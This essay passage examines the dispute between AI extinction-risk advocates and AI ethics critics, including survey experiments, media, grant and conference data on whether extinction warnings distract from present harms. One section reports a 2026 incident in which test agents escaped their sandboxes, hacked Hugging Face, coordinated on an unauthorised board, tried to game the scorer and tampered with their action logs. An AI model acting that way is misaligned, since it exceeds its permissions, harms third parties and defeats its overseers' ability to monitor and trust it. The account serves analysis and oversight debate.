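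A *Nature* editorial called for future consultations to include representatives of communities at particular risk. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on an economics blog, dismissed this as "standard lameness", but also faulted the editorial for rejecting fears about advanced AI without engaging with them. AI risk advocates have sometimes been just as dismissive. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that some have called the critics' concerns politically one-sided "pet issues". An advocate who says this without a view on how likely or serious the harms are is applying precaution selectively.

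Bristow and colleagues also describe the critics' explanation for the imbalance. A biased credit score or a faulty facial recognition match rarely harms a wealthy researcher, whereas extinction would kill her too, so she finds extinction the easiest AI danger to imagine. This may well be true, but extinction would also kill the migrants and the gig workers, so someone who puts the worst-off first still has reason to prevent it. The critics' point has more force in the choice of remedies, because people absent from the discussion can't say which burdens and dangers matter to them.

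### Policies that both camps support

When the institute answered the critics in 2023, it said it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers. It listed measures it had supported, including the European AI Act, action by American regulators against misleading claims about AI, and arms control for autonomous weapons.

Its record since then is fairly good on deepfakes and children. In 2024 it joined ControlAI and others in a campaign to ban deepfakes. In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companions (chatbots that people treat as friends or partners). The partnership is meant to produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for residents to report harm. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a meeting where ministers and UN officials urged countries to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

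Other advocates have also worked on present harms. Andrew Critch, a researcher who worries about extinction and signed the pause letter, organised an open letter in February 2024 that asked governments to make harmful deepfakes a crime and to hold AI companies responsible for preventing them. Joy Buolamwini, one of the best-known AI ethics critics, signed it. MIRI works almost entirely on superintelligence, but specialising in this way is consistent as long as it doesn't oppose work on other dangers.

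These campaigns may be partly tactical. Deepfakes are easier to explain to a politician than superintelligence, and a law that makes developers liable for deepfakes would be a useful precedent for superintelligence. AI risk groups have done much less about the harms that DAIR put first, such as the treatment of workers and the taking of data.

Some AI ethics critics have moved towards precaution about the future. "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed", a paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, where she now works, recommends against developing a whole class of systems. All Tech Is Human discusses the paper in *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*.

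Arnold and Toner list policies that each side could support for its own reasons. Governments need staff who understand AI to investigate both biased and dangerous systems. Better measurement, independent audits, public records of AI incidents, disclosure rules, and clear liability for developers would also help with both. Arnold and Toner warned in 2024 that while the two camps fought each other, industry lobbyists were pulling ahead of both. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* likewise argues that acting on present problems would reduce the longer-term risks, and the safety researchers Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that people should discuss both.

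The agreement does not extend to halting the development of frontier models. Audits and liability would not stop anyone from training a more capable model, so someone who expects such a model to kill everyone won't accept them as a substitute for a halt.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

El Louadi wrote "none observed" beside the speculative risks in his November 2025 table. Eight months later, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models that had weaker safeguards than its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says no human directed these actions.

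The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

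In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company for neglecting basic engineering and says that talk of autonomous machines absolves it and makes its products look powerful. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) objects to reports that OpenAI's agents "wanted" an answer key. Both echo the 2023 statement by the AI ethics critics at DAIR, which held that the builders of a system are accountable, not the system itself.

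The evidence of negligence is strong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed some of this in late May, but that the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp how serious it was.

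Carelessness at OpenAI doesn't make the agents' behaviour less worrying, however. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that OpenAI was responsible for its models and had also lost control of them. Similarly, the *Challenger* exploded both because managers were careless and because the seals failed in the cold. Swoboda and colleagues answer a related argument, that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings, so society should concentrate on those. They reply that working out which failings matter most may require studying the disaster scenarios.

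The incident showed that AI agents can attack a company that nobody told them to attack, and that large numbers of them can cooperate to do it. This kind of event had been speculative and is now documented. El Louadi's table omits it, because the table's only entries for AI escaping human control involve superintelligence or systems that improve themselves. Sexual deepfakes went from speculative to documented in 2017. A policy of acting only on documented harms will always miss the first case of each kind, which is tolerable if the first case is small, as this one was. Scientific American reports that the intruder reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

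Some of what happened matches the theory behind the fear of extinction, which predicts that a system with almost any goal will try to gain access and resources because they help with most goals. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. But nothing in the published findings suggests that the agents aimed to hurt anyone or to keep themselves running. Greenblatt reports that they seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. OpenAI began shutting the tests down after its monitoring raised an alarm, and the agents didn't prevent it.

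Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, draws the most alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to an AI takeover that starts inside an AI company. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside such a company. She presents this as her personal view, and "halfway" is hard to assess because nobody knows what the rest involves. Cheating on a test is also far from surviving a determined effort to switch the system off.

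How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on how much more likely they think such an incident is in a world heading for one than in a world that isn't. If someone put the chance at 10 per cent and thinks the incident was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, her odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18 per cent. If she agrees with Khlaaf that such poor security would have led to a break-in either way, she should stay at 10 per cent.

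Outsiders can't easily settle which of them is right. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood Research limited their investigation to the agents' behaviour, so it did not cover whether the company's safeguards had been adequate. Two years earlier, Arnold and Toner had proposed a public system for tracking AI incidents, with government funding and investigatory powers.

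## Experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

The AI ethics critics' complaint is more serious if warnings about extinction divert worry, money or time from the harms AI already causes. If they don't, an advocate who worries only about extinction may have odd priorities, but her warnings hurt nobody. The distraction hypothesis is that the warnings do divert these resources, and researchers can test it.

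The test has to compare the attention that present harms get with what they would have got without the warnings. Suppose a foundation gave $10 million to groups working on biased algorithms and nothing to groups working on extinction in 2022, then gave them $12 million and $20 million respectively in 2024. The bias groups' share fell from 100 to 38 per cent, but their funding rose by $2 million. If the foundation would otherwise have given them $15 million in 2024, the warnings cost them $3 million. If it would have stayed at $10 million, the warnings may have helped them by making the foundation take AI more seriously.

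Extinction warnings may also distract some groups and not others. A warning could leave the public as worried about bias as before but still change what journalists cover, what foundations fund or what lawmakers hold hearings on.

### Three experiments with headlines

The most direct test is about ordinary people's worries. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

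Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about AI's present harms, the third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone.

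Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. They judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if this figure is below 0.05.

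| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause an existential catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
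| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the extinction headlines distracted individuals from present harms, they should have lowered the ratings for those harms. Six of the seven estimates were increases instead, although only one is clearly more than chance.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi measured the same thing in June with more people and found no fall. Participants rated one statement of each kind in May but all of them in June, so the May result may not be a fluke. But the June figures imply that any fall was probably smaller than about 0.2 points on each ten-point rating.

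Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are much more worried about present risks. The ratings for capability and likelihood support this, but the ratings for impact don't. Anyone would also rate AI as more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, a harm it is already causing. The impact ratings are odd, because a catastrophe for the whole species should presumably score higher than biased decisions or lost jobs. Many participants may not have taken the catastrophic statements literally.

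### What a few headlines can show

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately make people dismiss concerns about bias. They can't measure the effect of months of such coverage. By 2024, even the participants who read no headlines in the experiments had lived through a year of extinction warnings. If those warnings had already distracted the public, they would have affected all four groups alike, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

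Rating scales also let participants express high concern about every danger, while a foundation with a fixed budget has to fund some at the expense of others. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the dangers and to sign a petition for responsible AI, but they base their conclusion on the ratings.

The idea that one worry displaces another, which psychologists call the "finite pool of worry", is older than the dispute about AI. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* explains the rival idea, that a person frightened by one danger becomes more alert to others. The pandemic let researchers compare the two ideas. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that concern about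 climate change had fallen, and participants considered climate change a bigger threat than Covid-19.

Other research points the other way. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* calls the evidence mixed and cites findings that, during the pandemic, people discussed climate change less online and paid less attention to climate news. Perhaps people can stay worried about a danger while spending less time on it. That would matter for AI because campaigners compete for people's time as well as their concern.

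### Which warnings move people

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages about the dangers of AI on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). There were three messages each about jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

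Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. Participants more often picked the other three themes as least compelling, and extinction ranked last. Extinction did better among people aged 18 to 24 but still ranked only fourth out of six.

Each theme had only three messages, so the ranking depends partly on their wording. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Job loss to AI is also partly a forecast, so the test shows that people prefer concrete dangers to abstract ones, which is not quite the same as preferring documented harms to speculative ones. Nobody checked whether participants later signed a petition or contacted a politician.

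The message test can't show whether someone who reads about extinction then cares less about jobs, but it makes one route to distraction less plausible. If extinction were so gripping that people stopped thinking about everything else, it should not have come last. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through all the warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero too until late August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to suicides.

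Most of these researchers work for advocacy organisations and want the public to demand rules that would prevent an AI catastrophe. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. Advocates who follow that advice will draw attention to more immediate harms, though critics may not welcome this if the aim is to win support for rules against catastrophe.

### News coverage

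Extinction takes up a fairly small part of the news about AI. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, that mentioned some harm from AI. About 51 per cent mentioned societal harms such as lost jobs and political deception, 33 per cent mentioned harms to legal rights such as privacy, and 7 per cent mentioned existential risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly finds that journalists put more weight on tangible harms to society than researchers do.

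The warnings could still have reduced coverage of present harms, and the percentages combine articles from before and after spring 2023. Allaham and colleagues also failed to retrieve about three-quarters of the articles they had selected, many of them behind paywalls. Critics who care most about AI's use of energy and water have the strongest grounds for complaint, since environmental harm appeared in under 2 per cent of the articles, about a quarter as many as mentioned existential risk.

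### Grants and research papers

In late 2023, an AI policy worker who leaned towards the camp that worries about extinction made the earliest attempt to measure the effect on institutions, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on it. Searches for prominent AI ethics critics and their organisations had mostly held steady or risen since the spring. In a statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, interest in extinction had little detectable effect on most of these searches, though it seemed to reduce searches about copyright. The model assumed that nothing else affected both kinds of interest, which is doubtful.

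The critics also continued to receive funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations often plan grants months ahead, and a few grants from 2023 can't show what happened later or what the critics would have received without the extinction warnings.

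Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total, with the sharpest change between 2023 and 2024. Papers on AI ethics stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent, and because the conferences were growing, their number nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. Safety research therefore seems to have taken its added share mainly from topics other than ethics.

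But ethics research might have grown faster without it. At the machine-learning and language conferences, where nearly all the safety papers appear, ethics had fallen to 4.2 per cent of papers by 2025. Silva fears that the narrower concerns of safety research will become the standard for the whole field. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and none of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities.

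But few of those safety papers are about catastrophe. Only 28 deal mainly with keeping AI under control, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most study how models work inside, how to make them misbehave or how to train them to behave. This work is mostly about the everyday behaviour of models, although fear of extinction may have helped to fund it.

The two fields also have little contact. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stay within a single field. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), 95.4 per cent of papers in the two fields do not engage with the other field. Researchers who never work together can still compete for the same money, so tracing their grants would be a better test of that competition than counting their papers.

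### What reaches the agenda

Public concern may not be enough to keep a harm on the agenda. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when voters give an issue low priority, as they do with AI, elites and institutions mostly decide the policy. A minister could then leave bias out of a summit's programme even if voters were still just as worried about it.

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 categories, including discrimination and misinformation. They criticize a "visibility gap" between this research and prominent international efforts such as Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, which they argue gave priority to speculative catastrophes. Their review shows that plenty of research on present harms was available, but they did not count what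 the governments discussed.

The British summit does fit their description. Three of its four round tables on risk covered dangers related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that international meetings suit global dangers, just as climate summits focus on global warming rather than habitat loss. Their defence is fair as long as another meeting of similar standing covers the other risks.

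AI companies' own rules are perhaps a clearer case. The largest developers publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. Silva notes that these concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control, and that most do not include racial discrimination, with Nvidia and Cohere as partial exceptions. But the companies might have left out this documented harm even without the extinction warnings, in which case the warnings did not cause the omission.

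The evidence about lawmakers is mixed too. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, although it came at the height of the extinction warnings. Arvind Narayanan, who had complained with Lazar and Howard in May 2023 that extinction was dominating the discussion, has since said he was wrong about distraction. He thinks the two camps have often helped each other in policy, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

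Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied 15 hours of testimony from six AI hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Two of the hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which were already problems. Leach agrees with the critics that senators neglected present harms, but mostly blames other ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that America must stay ahead of China. The subcommittee's chairman thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he still dismissed a pause because he didn't think one would happen.

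If Leach is right, speculative benefits distracted the senators more than speculative dangers did. However, Leach was looking for shared assumptions and did not measure how long the senators spent on each subject. Elsewhere, politicians have raised present and speculative dangers together. At a House round table in April 2026, members brought up leaks of government data, pornographic deepfakes and existential fears, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords has warned policymakers not to let apocalyptic fears distract them from more immediate problems.

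Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review this dispute and call it unresolved. They think Hoes and Gilardi's results count against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals but leave open how the warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. That conclusion is reasonable, because the figures on grants, papers and hearings mostly don't show what would have happened without the warnings.

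### A study that could settle it

A better study would track grants or legislative time from several years before 2023 to several years after, and sort them into present harms, extinction and everything else. Comparing totals before and after would not isolate the effect of the warnings, because ChatGPT appeared less than four months before the pause letter and raised interest in every aspect of AI.

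Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing institutions that took up the warnings with institutions that ignored them. Suppose both kinds of foundation had been increasing their grants for work on present harms at the same rate until 2023. If those grants then grew by 50 per cent at foundations that ignored the warnings but only 20 per cent at those that took them up, the warnings probably deprived that work of some money. The researchers would also need the total for all foundations, since one funder may give more when another gives less.

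A real experiment might be possible with lawmakers. A group that planned to brief 200 of them about extinction could randomly choose half to brief first and brief the rest six months later. In the meantime, researchers would count each half's questions, bills and amendments about deepfakes, bias and surveillance. If extinction warnings distract lawmakers from present harms, the half already briefed should produce fewer. Critics and advocates could agree beforehand on how large a difference would count as distraction, so that neither side could easily explain away the result.
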